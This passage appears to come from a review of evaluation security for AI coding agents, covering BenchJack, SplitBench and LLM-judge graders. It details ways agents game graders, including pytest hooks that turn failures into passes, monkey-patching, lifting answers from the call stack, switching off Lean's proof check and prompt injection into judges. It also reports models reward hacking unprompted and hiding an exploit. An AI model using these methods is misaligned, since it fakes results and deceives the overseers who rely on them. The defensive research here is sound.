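3. The test runner, pytest, starts and automatically loads `conftest.py`, which projects normally use to configure their tests. The solver's code now runs with the evaluator's permissions, although its only role should be to undergo the tests.
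4. The tests run, and some fail. The added file has registered a hook, a function that pytest calls as it records each result, and the hook changes every failure to a pass. Only the evaluator should be able to write observations, but here the solver rewrites them.

The harness then reads a list of passes and counts the task as solved. The official tests ran in full, but the reports were false.

Deleting any new `conftest.py` before the tests run would stop the tampering in this file, but the solver's code would still run in the evaluator's process because the tests have to import the repaired source code. Imported Python code can replace functions elsewhere in the same running program (monkey-patching), so a solver could hide the same tampering in a source file. The harness can't delete that file because it also contains the fix.

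### What BenchJack found in ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues looked for the same kind of flaw elsewhere. They reviewed reported cases of reward hacking (raising the measured score without doing the intended task) and sorted the causes into eight classes. They then built BenchJack to search benchmarks for these flaws automatically.

BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in these experiments, through three stages. The agent first sets up the benchmark and maps every point where the grader handles something the solver can influence. It then checks those points for flaws from the eight classes, using conventional code scanners to help, which can list every place where a grader executes text as code. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and keeps revising it to earn the highest possible score without solving any task.

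The exploit must start the benchmark through the official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. Without these rules, BenchJack could edit the benchmark before the run, which would not show whether the benchmark is secure.

| Class of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw behind the exploit |
|---|---|
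| V1: solver and grader share an environment or a process | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| V2: the solver can reach the reference answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| V3: the grader parses or executes the solver's data as code | NetArena, AgentBench |
| V4: the solver's text can manipulate a language model that acts as judge | None |
| V5: the scorer matches text too loosely | WebArena |
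| V6: gaps in the scoring logic give credit for an unfinished task | MLE-Bench |
| V7: the grader trusts output that the solver can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| V8: the solver has needless powers, such as root access or open internet | None |

BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks and scored near-perfectly on every one except AgentBench. AgentBench's tasks differ so much that one exploit could not cover them all. The exploit passed every task in one subset but scored below 90% overall. In eight benchmarks, the exploit relied on a shared environment, on the grader executing the solver's data or on the grader accepting output that the solver could change. In the other two, MLE-Bench and WebArena, it relied mainly on exposed answers and weak scoring.

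BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total, most of which affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of a benchmark's security, because many flaws in separate tasks may barely change the score, while one flaw in the shared grading code can raise it to 100%.

These are an auditor's exploits and do not prove that any ranked model cheated. BenchJack shows that *h*, the chance in the earlier formula of turning an unsolved attempt into a pass, can come close to 1 for a solver that knows the exploit. It does not measure *h* for the models on a leaderboard, which may never have looked for one. Wang and colleagues cite a released model that gamed SWE-bench with a different permission, read access alone. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4%, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, worth roughly 20 points, from the repository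 history.

BenchJack also misses flaws. Zheng and colleagues compared it with their own tool, BenchShield, on three benchmarks where human reviewers had confirmed how agents cheated. BenchJack found between 23% and 94% of the complete exploit paths, depending on the benchmark, and BenchShield found between 77% and 100%. The result favours the developers' own tool, but even BenchShield missed some paths, so a clean audit doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of flaws.

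Patching the flaws was much harder than finding them. After Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, the original exploits hardly worked. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixing such flaws requires undoing design choices rather than patching bugs.

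The researchers got better results on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which they chose because the first repair had already helped there. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit under 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Because of how these four were chosen, the result is little evidence about the other six benchmarks. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack had run out of exploits, and a different attacker might still find one.

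### Models that tampered without instructions

BenchJack's developers built it to look for exploits, but METR's June 2025 report showed that models under evaluation were already finding similar ones without being told to. In one case that Houlamy and colleagues cite, a model with write access to the scoring code replaced the evaluator with a few lines of code that accepted every submission.

The model mentioned earlier that took the correct answer from a running scorer found it in the call stack, Python's record of unfinished function calls and their data. The scorer had calculated the answer before it called the model's code, which could then search the stack and return the answer as its own. Removing an answer file from the container would not have helped, because the scorer calculated the answer during the run. The model's code could reach the answer because both programs shared a process,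 which lets one program read the other's data as well as change it.

According to Wang and colleagues, METR saw reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They don't break that figure down by task, so a few tasks with exposed scoring code may account for much of it. Both models are also more than a year old and several generations behind the current ones. The figure is good evidence that agents tamper without an attacker's help, but it can't be used to estimate how often today's agents do so.

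Checking for tampering after a run is a weaker safeguard than preventing it. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Mythos Preview that describes a model running an exploit and then deleting it to avoid detection. An inspector who saw only the final files would have missed the exploit.

### Moving the work to a clean environment

The alternative is to grade the candidate in an environment that the solver has never touched. Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench captures the agent's work when the agent finishes and copies it into a fresh environment for the tests. How much protection this gives depends on how each step is done.

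The harness should first stop the solver's environment, including any background processes. An agent can start a process that keeps running after its last message, and that process could change files while the harness copies them or interfere with the tests once they begin.

Next, the harness copies only the files that the benchmark's author declared in advance. In the ABS task, these would be the interpreter's source files. An altered download utility, a replaced test runner or a poisoned cache would not be on the list, so it would disappear with the old container. The harness should also reject symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, because a link with a listed name could cause it to copy a file that is not on the list.

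The declared list works like an allowlist, so only the files on it reach the tests. SWE-bench's restoration of listed test files works like a blocklist and misses any file that its developers forgot to list. With a declared list, the nine-line `conftest.py` would not reach the tests unless the author had declared the whole repository as the candidate.

The harness then starts a container from a clean image, the stored template that contains the original tools and dependencies. It adds the candidate before the official tests so the candidate can't overwrite them. It should also keep the tests and the scoring code under a separate account, so the candidate's code can't change them when it runs.

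One clean container may not be enough for a task with several tests. While converting Terminal-Bench tasks, Houlamy and colleagues found a problem in one that requires a single program to work in both Python and C. The tests run the program as Python and then run the compiled C version in the same environment. The Python run can therefore replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer, so a submission can pass even if its C code prints nothing. SplitBench avoids this by starting a fresh environment for each test, or for each group of tests that the benchmark runs together.

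These steps remove the solver's control over files and tools before grading starts, but the candidate's code can still interfere once the tests load it, as in the monkey-patching example. Preventing that requires producing the verdict outside the environment where the code runs, which is the next separation.

A strict list of allowed files can also make correct solutions fail, because some bug fixes require a new dependency or a change to a build file that the harness would discard. The benchmark's author has to decide which files to accept for each task, preferably after running the reference solution through the same handoff, since a failure there means the list is too narrow.

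A solution is harder to move when the task asks for a working machine. Suppose an agent has to configure a web server and leave it running. Copying a few files may lose part of the solution, but copying the whole disk also copies any tools the agent has altered. The evaluator could instead leave the server running and send it requests from another machine, so the test doesn't use the altered tools. This works when the task can be judged from the server's replies, but not when the grader has to inspect the machine itself.

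### Tests that the solver may use

Programmers depend on tests while they work, so a benchmark that withheld them would measure an unnatural way of programming. The harness can instead give the solver a set of tests separate from the official copy, let it run, edit or delete them freely, and discard that set before grading.

Some tasks require the agent to write new tests. Those tests are part of the candidate submission, and the evaluator can check whether they catch known bugs.

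The solver's copy should not contain every official case with its expected answer, because the solver could then write code that returns those answers. In the ABS task, the author could show that `"abcdef"[::2]` should return `"ace"` and use different strings and steps for grading. The solver would still learn quickly whether its interpreter crashes or reverses a list incorrectly.

An agent can also disable checks inside the code it is repairing. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case in which an agent commented out a failing assertion, a line that stops a program when some condition is false. Fresh copies of the official tests would not restore that line, because it was part of the code the agent submitted. If the assertion matters to the task, the official tests have to check the same condition separately.

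### What current frameworks isolate

Most evaluation frameworks separate the agent from the host computer, but fewer separate it from the place where the tests run. The table follows the comparison by Houlamy and colleagues. "Harbor, separate" is the mode in which Harbor runs its grader in a separate environment.

| Framework | Where the tests run | What the separation protects | What the solver can still influence |
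|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually in the agent's sandbox | The scorer's own process, which runs on the host | Files, tools and processes in the sandbox |
| SWE-bench harness | In a fresh container | The listed test files and the original tools | Other files in the patch, and the test log |
| METR Task Standard | In the agent's container | Scoring files, through separate user accounts | The rest of the shared container, as far as its account allows |
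| SWE-Lancer | On the agent's machine | No separate grading environment | Files, tools and processes on the machine |
| Harbor, shared (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | In the agent's container | No separate grading environment | Files, tools and processes in the container |
| Harbor, separate (DeepSWE v1.1) | In a separate environment | The original tools, which the agent never touched | Any file that the patch adds |

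The table describes how these frameworks usually grade a task that requires running the agent's code. If an Inspect AI task only asks for a number or a flag, the scorer can check the answer on the host without using the agent's sandbox. But if the scorer has to run the agent's program, it typically does so in that sandbox, alongside whatever the agent left there. A benchmark can therefore use a framework that supports isolation and still run its tests in an environment the agent has altered.

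METR's Task Standard relies on Unix user accounts. The operating system can prevent the agent's account from reading or changing files that belong to the scoring account, so the answer can stay hidden even when both accounts share a container. The protection fails if the agent has root access, which overrides ordinary file permissions. It is also incomplete if the scoring code calls a program or loads a library that the agent's account can change.

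SWE-bench's harness and Harbor's separate mode both start from a clean environment and then apply the agent's patch. This removes background processes and altered system tools, but the patch can still bring in a harmful configuration file. A clean container therefore gives much less protection unless the files passed into it are tightly restricted. The SWE-bench harness also takes its verdict from the test log. According to a comment in its code, a patch can print lines that look like passing tests. The harness catches these only if the test command also ends with an error.

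Houlamy and colleagues developed SplitBench as an alternative to these frameworks, so they have an interest in showing the frameworks' gaps. But their description of where each framework runs the tests is specific enough for others to check, and it fits BenchJack's results for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Frameworks also change; for example, Harbor recently added the Rewardkit Worker, a tool for running submitted code under a restricted account.

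### Settings that travel with the candidate

A task in Terminal-Bench 3 shows that even a separate grader can introduce a weakness of its own. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The decisive check is done by Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, which confirms that the proof has the form the theorem requires. Faults in the rest of the system cannot make a false proof acceptable.

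According to Zheng and colleagues, the agent edited the proof's source file to turn on a debugging option that skips the kernel's check, then supplied a term that did not prove the theorem. The grader ran in isolation, applied the agent's patch and rebuilt the project from scratch. It followed its procedure correctly, but that procedure relied on the kernel's check, which the submitted file had disabled, so the run received the full reward of 1.00.

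The agent had also tried to edit a stored build cache, then abandoned the attempt. That edit never entered the patch and did not affect the result. The handoff kept out changes to the cache but not changes to the proof file, because the agent was supposed to submit that file.

Limiting the candidate to declared files would not have prevented this, since any sensible list includes the proof. Rejecting every file that mentions the debugging option would stop this exploit, but Zheng and colleagues argue that such a rule treats only a symptom. It does not specify how the grader should handle other settings in the agent's files. They compare the problem to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

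A better rule is to let the agent supply the proof but let only the grader choose how to check it. After building the project, the grader could pass the finished proof to a separate copy of the kernel with every check switched on. The submitted file's options would then affect only the build. The grader would also have to supply its own statement of the theorem, so that the agent couldn't substitute an easier one.

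The same rule applies to ordinary software. A project may contain settings for its compiler and test runner, and some tests won't work without them. The grader should take those settings from the clean image and treat changes to them as part of the candidate only when the task asks for them. The Lean case is more awkward because a single file can contain both the work and an instruction for checking it.

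### A separate machine that the solver can reach

Putting the grader on another machine adds little protection if the solver can log in to it. An agent with a working password could change even a clean image, official tests and a properly restricted handoff before grading begins. The risk is greatest when the solver and the grader share an internal network, where administrators sometimes rely on the outer firewall and leave weak passwords on the machines behind it.

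An experiment by the cybersecurity company Darktrace suggests that agents may try such a route unprompted. IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?* reports that Darktrace placed AI agents in a simulated corporate environment, where they used traditional hacking techniques to reach an objective, reportedly without explicit instructions and with no attacker present. Darktrace benefits commercially when businesses worry about such behaviour, so its findings need independent confirmation. Phil Harris, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that nothing in the research was "expressly remarkable", but agreed that enforcement has to be "very separate from the AI itself". OpenAI's agents had already behaved in much the same way on a larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face.

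The simplest protection is to start the grading machine only after the solver's environment has stopped, so the solver has no grader to attack while it works. The harness can collect the candidate itself, so the solver never needs an address or a password for the grader. The candidate's code will still run during the tests and could attack the grader then, so the test environment also needs to be cut off from the network unless the task requires a connection.

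Benchmarks that return scores while the agent works can't postpone grading until it has stopped. WildRoadBench, for example, accepts up to five submissions during a run, so its grader has to stay reachable. Such a grader should offer a single service that accepts a candidate and returns the permitted score, with remote logins and administrative tools on a network that the solver can't reach. That service is still a possible target, as OpenAI's package server was, so the evaluators should attack it themselves before giving an agent access to it.

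## Deciding the verdict outside the environment that runs the agent's code

A clean test environment does not stay clean for long, because the tests have to run the candidate.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a clean environment helps on its own. They took 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and moved each grader into a separate sandbox that received only listed files and directories from the agent. They then ran an automatic loop in which one agent attacked the grader and another repaired it, to try to close the remaining gaps. At each stage, they asked strong models to earn full credit without doing the task. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

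| What the attacker knew | Original grader (%) | Separate sandbox (%) | After repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| The grading code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

The separate sandbox defeated most of the published exploits but hardly hindered an attacker that had read the grading code. Some successful attacks exploited weak tests rather than forging reports, so better separation would not have stopped every attack. Others worked because the sandbox received too many of the agent's files. In a task to repair the astronomy library Astropy, it received the agent's whole working directory, so the agent's own test files could replace the genuine ones. The repair loop limited the transfer to the file that the agent had to fix.

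But as Houlamy and colleagues point out, even the repaired graders decide the verdict in the environment where the agent's code runs. Their framework, SplitBench, runs the candidate in one environment and judges its outputs outside that environment, where the expected answers stay. They call this split verification.

### The assumptions behind SplitBench

Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench on the assumption that the agent has every detail of its grading except the hidden data and a random seed. This is sensible for a public benchmark, because the grading code may be in the agent's training data. They also assume that the agent's code, once it runs, controls the whole environment it runs in and can return any output.

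SplitBench's design assumes that the benchmark's tests are adequate and that SplitBench's own components are trustworthy, although any successful attack on those components counts as a flaw. It also assumes that containers enforce their boundaries, which is the riskiest of these assumptions. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to act outside a container and gain full control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker, whose containers share the host's kernel, so a similar exploit would defeat every boundary in the design. Virtual machines could replace Docker without other changes and would give each environment its own kernel.

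The design has four security goals:

- **Mutual isolation.** The agent and the grader run in separate environments, and only the candidate passes from one to the other.
- **Verdict integrity.** The candidate's code cannot produce a pass by sending a false success report or by crashing the grader, even if it controls the environment that runs the tests.
- **Test case isolation.** One test cannot affect another.
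- **Access control.** The agent can reach only the resources that the task's policy allows.

A network allowlist that lets an agent reach its model provider may also let it use the provider's web search or file storage. The agent could then look up an answer or leave notes for a later run without contacting any other site. SplitBench therefore sends the agent's requests through a relay that, by default, forwards only requests for the model's output. The relay also adds the API key, so the agent never holds it.

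To achieve verdict integrity, SplitBench divides the grader into an evaluator, called the *adapter*, and a verifier, called the *Oracle*. The adapter has to run beside the candidate, which could take it over, so Houlamy and colleagues trust the adapter's reports no more than the candidate's own.

### One test in seven steps

The ABS task shows how this works. Its original test is a single file that contains the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, the expected value `"ace"` and the code that compares the two. All three sit in the environment where the agent's interpreter runs. SplitBench separates them as follows:

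1. **The agent works on the task.** It edits the interpreter in its own environment.
2. **SplitBench captures the candidate.** After the agent's environment has stopped, a capture program compares the interpreter's repository with the original and collects the changed files. It leaves out test files and the build cache. Because this program reads files that the agent controls, it has no network access and never executes them, and SplitBench checks its output again.
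3. **SplitBench rebuilds the work elsewhere.** It copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the task's original image and builds the modified interpreter.
4. **The Oracle releases a challenge.** This is a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, without their expected values.
5. **The adapter runs the expressions.** For this one, a correct interpreter returns a string with the value `"ace"`. The adapter reports the type and the value, but can't tell whether they are right.
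6. **SplitBench checks the format of the observation.** It rejects anything that is too large or has an unexpected structure.
7. **The Oracle judges the observation.** It finds that the reported value matches the `"ace"` in its hidden data. If every other result is also correct, the candidate passes.

The full conversion of this task covers 12 original tests with 109 inputs. It needed 560 lines of new grading code: a 57-line adapter script, a 244-line program that calls the interpreter and a 259-line Oracle.

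For some tasks, the verifier doesn't need to run candidate code. In Terminal-Bench's chess-best-move task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads that file, up to a size limit, and compares the moves with the expected ones, so there is no adapter for candidate code to take over.

### How the Oracle reaches a verdict

An Oracle consists of two functions, `plan` and `judge`. The `plan` function prepares the challenges from the hidden data. For each entry, such as the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` with its answer `"ace"`, it puts the expression into the challenge and keeps the answer on the trusted side.

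If the original test uses random inputs, `plan` generates them from the secret seed. An agent that knew the seed could generate the same inputs in advance and store the answers in its candidate. The ABS inputs are fixed, so the seed doesn't affect them.

The `judge` function receives the observation and the stored answers and returns a pass or a failure. For ABS, it applies the same rules as the original test. A string must match the expected string exactly, while an error message must begin with the expected text. For example, `"abcdef"[::0]` should produce an error about a step of zero. The function also counts the results, so a candidate can't pass by reporting only the easy ones. It always gives the same verdict for the same evidence, which SplitBench stores so the benchmark's operator can recompute any verdict later.

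A candidate that has taken over the adapter cannot fake a pass by reporting that every test succeeded, because `judge` checks values and ignores such claims. The candidate could report `"ace"`, but the hidden data never enter its environment, so it would have to work out every second letter of `"abcdef"`, which is part of the task.

This protection depends on the answers being hard to produce without doing the work. If a task had ten yes/no tests and the candidate guessed at random, it would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts (1 in 2¹⁰). A candidate can often do better than random guessing, because the input may show which answer the test expects.

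An Oracle can also reach the wrong verdict by relying on what the candidate reports. For example, a test might ask for the number of records in a file and their average value, when the file has 20 records with a total value of 100. If the Oracle calculates the expected average by dividing 100 by the candidate's reported number of records, a candidate can claim that there are 10 records with an average of 10, and the two figures will look consistent. Houlamy and colleagues therefore forbid Oracles from computing an expected value from anything the candidate supplies.

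The limits on the observation's format protect the Oracle itself. An observation must be a single value in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and may contain only the fields that the task has declared, each with its own limit. SplitBench identifies which test an observation belongs to by the environment it came from, rather than by anything in the observation, so a candidate can't present one test's results as another's.

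A well-formed observation can still be dangerous. In one early conversion, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number from the candidate, so a huge number could have exhausted the grading machine's memory. After a review found this, the researchers put every Oracle under a memory limit.

### A fresh environment for each case

Each test or group of tests, which Houlamy and colleagues call a *case*, needs a fresh environment. In Terminal-Bench's polyglot-c-py task, for example, the Python side of a program could replace the C side.

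To save time, SplitBench builds the ABS interpreter once, takes a snapshot of the environment and starts each case from its own copy. The build happens before the Oracle releases any challenge, so it cannot use one case's inputs to prepare for another. A hostile candidate could plant a program in the snapshot during the build, but this would only give it control of the test environment, which the design already accounts for.

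Inputs within a case can still affect one another, because a single run of the interpreter evaluates all the expressions in a case. The 109 ABS inputs form four cases. Giving every input its own environment would isolate them more strictly, but it would take longer and depart from how the original benchmark runs its tests.

### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. They converted 180, including 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 112 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work. One agent wrote each conversion, and another looked for faults until it had none left to report.

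The researchers then ran four kinds of candidate through both SplitBench and the benchmark's original, or native, grader. The official solution had to pass both, and an unchanged workspace had to fail both. Plausible but wrong solutions had to receive the same verdict from each. Attacks that tampered with the grading had to fail SplitBench.

The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. All 180 would have cost about $3,000, an average of nearly $17, so some were much more expensive than the median. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and any changes made after the researchers revised their conversion rules. The reviews were worth paying for because they found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67.

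The native graders accepted 230 of the 429 tampering attacks, while SplitBench accepted none. The SplitBench result is less informative because the study included a conversion only if all its attacks failed SplitBench, which guaranteed a count of zero. That result still shows that the converting agents could build graders that resisted the attacks they had thought of.

A secure grader is of little use if it rejects honest work, so the researchers also compared the graders' verdicts on ordinary attempts. Two agents, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempted every task twice under each grader. The other grader then judged a copy of the same files. The researchers excluded five tasks from this comparison because they depended on things a copy of the files does not preserve, such as a running server.

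The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. The native grader used those files, while SplitBench used the official ones. In five others, the native grader counted crashed tests as passes. The last involved a program whose result depended on timing, so it could pass one run and fail the next.

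The 98.7% slightly overstates the agreement. It excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because two conversions wrongly rejected symbolic links. Counting these as disagreements would lower the rate only to 98.2%. The tasks also remained about as difficult. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in the two rounds under the native graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT passed 142 in both rounds under the native graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench.

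### Attacks on the converted tasks

In a harder security test, Houlamy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain passes without solving the tasks. It attempted each of the 180 tasks twice, once knowing only the task and SplitBench's general design, and once also having the adapter and the Oracle's code. It never received the hidden data.

| Result | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
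| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because of weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

With full knowledge, 42 of the 168 completed attacks (25%) passed. Weak tests account for 33 of these. SplitBench could not have removed that weakness because its conversions keep the original tests' conditions. The researchers gave the 47 weak-test passes from both columns to the native graders, which accepted 40. The other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. Another five full-knowledge attacks used answers that were already public.

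The remaining four passes, about 2% of completed attacks, provide more evidence about the conversions and the split design. In chess-best-move, the attacker read the expected answer in a comment in the Oracle's code. The limited-knowledge attacks exposed a similar oversight in the pypi-server task, whose conversion never checked the server that the agent had to set up. The automatic review had missed both errors. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion if nobody runs a campaign of attacks like theirs.

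The three faked implementations show a limit of the design. In a DeepSWE task, the agent must add rolling statistics, such as moving averages, to a data library called narwhals. The attacker's code passed the requests to pandas, which already calculates these statistics. In a Terminal-Bench task, the agent must make a library reject header values that contain line breaks. The attacker left the library unrepaired and replaced the adapter's function with one that looked for line breaks and reported a rejection. In a third task, on network streams, the attacker's code stopped the tests from running and wrote the whole observation itself. The attacker could infer the expected errors and blocked calls from the task and the Oracle's code.

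These cases show that keeping the answers secret prevents forgery only when the candidate cannot predict them or obtain them by another method. Houlamy and colleagues' claim that even an agent in full control of the test environment "cannot forge a pass" is therefore too strong. They acknowledge the limit later in their paper, but they classify the three passes separately from flaws in SplitBench. That is fair if a flaw means a broken boundary, since no hidden data escaped. A benchmark operator who wants to know whether the agent did the work would still have received the wrong verdict in all three cases.

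The native graders rejected these three candidates, but only because the attacker had written them for SplitBench's adapter. Code that runs inside a native test program can forge a success report without producing any correct value, so an attack aimed at the native grader should be easier. The researchers tried to measure this, but safeguards stopped 264 of the 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed the native grader without solving the task. SplitBench graded the same 71 submissions and rejected 55, but the attacker had not designed them to fool SplitBench.

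Several features of the main experiment limit what it shows about security. Safeguards stopped 12 full-knowledge attacks, so their outcomes are unknown. The success rate across the 180 tasks would have been 23% if all 12 had failed and 30% if all had succeeded. The attacker also had only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, and more attempts might have broken more tasks. In Zeng and colleagues' study, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts on the repaired graders but broke 71.6% of the tasks at least once. These rates are not directly comparable with SplitBench's 25% because the studies used different attackers and only some of the same tasks.

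The attacker's instructions also prohibited escaping the container, gaining extra privileges or attacking the relay, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have intervened. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code of those components separately. The experiment therefore tests how SplitBench judges a candidate, but provides no evidence that its containers would withstand an attack.

Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, leave another gap. Some DeepSWE tasks have thousands of them, and converting each one would take a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the Oracle therefore accepts the test program's own report of which regression tests passed, and the candidate can forge that report. The candidate must still return correct values for the new feature, so it cannot pass the task by forgery alone. But an agent could add the feature, break an existing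 one and forge the report to hide the damage.

The people who built SplitBench also designed these tests and reviewed how AI agents had classified the successful attacks. No outside group appears to have repeated the work yet. Houlamy and colleagues promise to release the framework, the conversions and the record of every reported attempt when the paper is published. Other researchers could then recompute the verdicts from the stored evidence and, more usefully, attack the system with different models.

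### Keeping the answers in the same container

Harbor, the framework behind both benchmarks, has added some of the same protections in stages. Harbor (2026) introduced a separate grading sandbox in May. The grader can use its own software and computing resources there, but it still shares the sandbox with any submitted code it runs.

Harbor also has Rewardkit, a toolkit for writing graders that runs a task's checks and writes their scores to a file. Harbor's documentation describes an option that runs a check on a temporary layer of files and discards the changes afterwards. This keeps one check from altering the files the next one reads, but the grader's author has to switch it on.

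Houlamy and colleagues report that Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker in October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, and that Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. The Worker runs submitted code under a restricted account. Like SplitBench, it is based on the premise that the code should not report its own result, but the two systems separate the code from the verdict at different points.

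| | Rewardkit Worker | SplitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answers are | In the container that runs the submitted code | Outside that container |
| What protects them | File permissions | The container's boundary |
| Who decides to use it | Each task's author | The framework applies it to every task |
| Where the test cases run | In one shared container | In a fresh environment for each case |

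The Worker is more vulnerable than SplitBench to mistakes inside the container. If a task's author leaves an answer file readable by every account, or the image contains a faulty program that runs with full privileges, submitted code may reach the answers. The same mistakes would not expose the answers in SplitBench, which keeps them elsewhere. An attack on the kernel could defeat both, as long as SplitBench runs on Docker.

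The Worker also limits only running time and output size, so any other restrictions, such as those on memory and network access, depend on the container. According to its design document, a grader can still record a false pass if it relies on the submitted program's exit code. But an author can presumably add the Worker to an existing grader without writing an adapter and an Oracle. It would be a clear improvement for a benchmark that now runs everything under one account.

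MirrorCode, which Adamczewski and colleagues published in 2026, is closer to SplitBench. Its tasks are to rebuild programs from their behaviour, and Houlamy and colleagues report that it compares the outputs outside the containers that run the agents' code. Checking the results is simpler in MirrorCode because every task requires the rebuilt program's output to match a reference. SplitBench covers libraries, interpreters and many other kinds of work, so it needs a separate Oracle for each task.

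Houlamy and colleagues call SplitBench the first framework in the scientific literature to separate running a task's tests from judging the results. The idea is older. In 2021, Mareš recommended checking contest solutions outside the sandbox, and MirrorCode applied the idea to one kind of agent task before SplitBench. SplitBench adds a way to apply it to existing benchmarks with widely varying tasks.

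### Tasks that SplitBench cannot grade

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 conflicted with SplitBench's design, all from Terminal-Bench. Three of these required the agent to leave a process running, but SplitBench captures files only after the agent's environment has stopped, which ends the process. Harbor's separate sandbox has the same limitation. Many browser and desktop tasks would also have this problem, because success depends on the state of a running system.

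Four tasks set a speed target. The candidate controls the test environment, including any clock that the adapter reads there, so it could report any running time. A clock outside the environment would be harder to manipulate, but it would also count the time taken to start the tests and return the results. For a program that should finish in milliseconds, those delays could hide the difference between fast and slow solutions.

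Another five tasks required special system privileges or changes to system directories, and two produced work outside any set of directories that SplitBench could reasonably capture. SplitBench gives the test environment no special privileges. It copies only each file's contents, its basic type and whether it can run as a program, so it loses details such as file ownership, which some tasks require the agent to set.

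The Oracle also judges each case separately, so it cannot check a property that appears only when several fresh runs are compared. It cannot grade work that needs the internet during testing either, because the test environment has no network connection.

The other eight exclusions had practical causes. Four tasks were too large, one needed more computing power than the researchers' machine had, and a safety filter stopped the conversion of another. In the last two, the solution supplied with the benchmark failed the benchmark's tests.

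## Language models as graders and reviewers

SplitBench's Oracle can judge answers with ordinary code because its tasks have rules for what counts as correct. There are no such rules for whether a financial memo is well argued or a web page is pleasant to use, so many benchmarks use a language model, often called an LLM judge, to decide. If the model's judgement determines the score, the model is the verifier. A model can also look for cheating in runs that ordinary code has already graded.

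In both uses, the model reads what the solver wrote. It may read only the finished work, or also the solver's summary of it, or the full transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a transcript as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The solver controls nearly all of this except the instruction, since even a tool's output may be text that the solver's own program printed. Code that compares an answer with `"ace"` ignores everything else, but any sentence a language model reads can affect its verdict. Each extra document therefore gives the model more evidence but also gives the solver another way to influence the verdict.

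### Instructions hidden in the work

A language model grader receives its grading rules and the work it grades as one stream of text. If the work contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and in effect it lets the solver change the verifier's rules.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent can manipulate the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. For two kinds of check, WebArena pastes the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the grading rules end and the answer begins. An answer written to look like grading guidance can therefore change the verdict, and a single verdict decides whether the agent passes the task.

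*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) measured the effect of inserting a line in essays that told the model to award the maximum score. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. The grading prompt had no protection against such commands. A prompt that marks where the essay begins and ends and tells the model to ignore any commands inside it should do better, although the model might not follow that instruction.

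*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) has software convert each submission to a standard form before the model reads it. This can expose or remove instructions hidden in formatting, unusual characters or blank space. The system also reports suspected injections as part of the evaluation. This kind of cleaning does not remove false claims written in ordinary sentences.

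### False accounts of the work

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much an agent's false account of its reasoning can change a model's verdict. The researchers took 800 transcripts of agents working on websites and had a model rewrite the agents' stated reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models then judged both versions.

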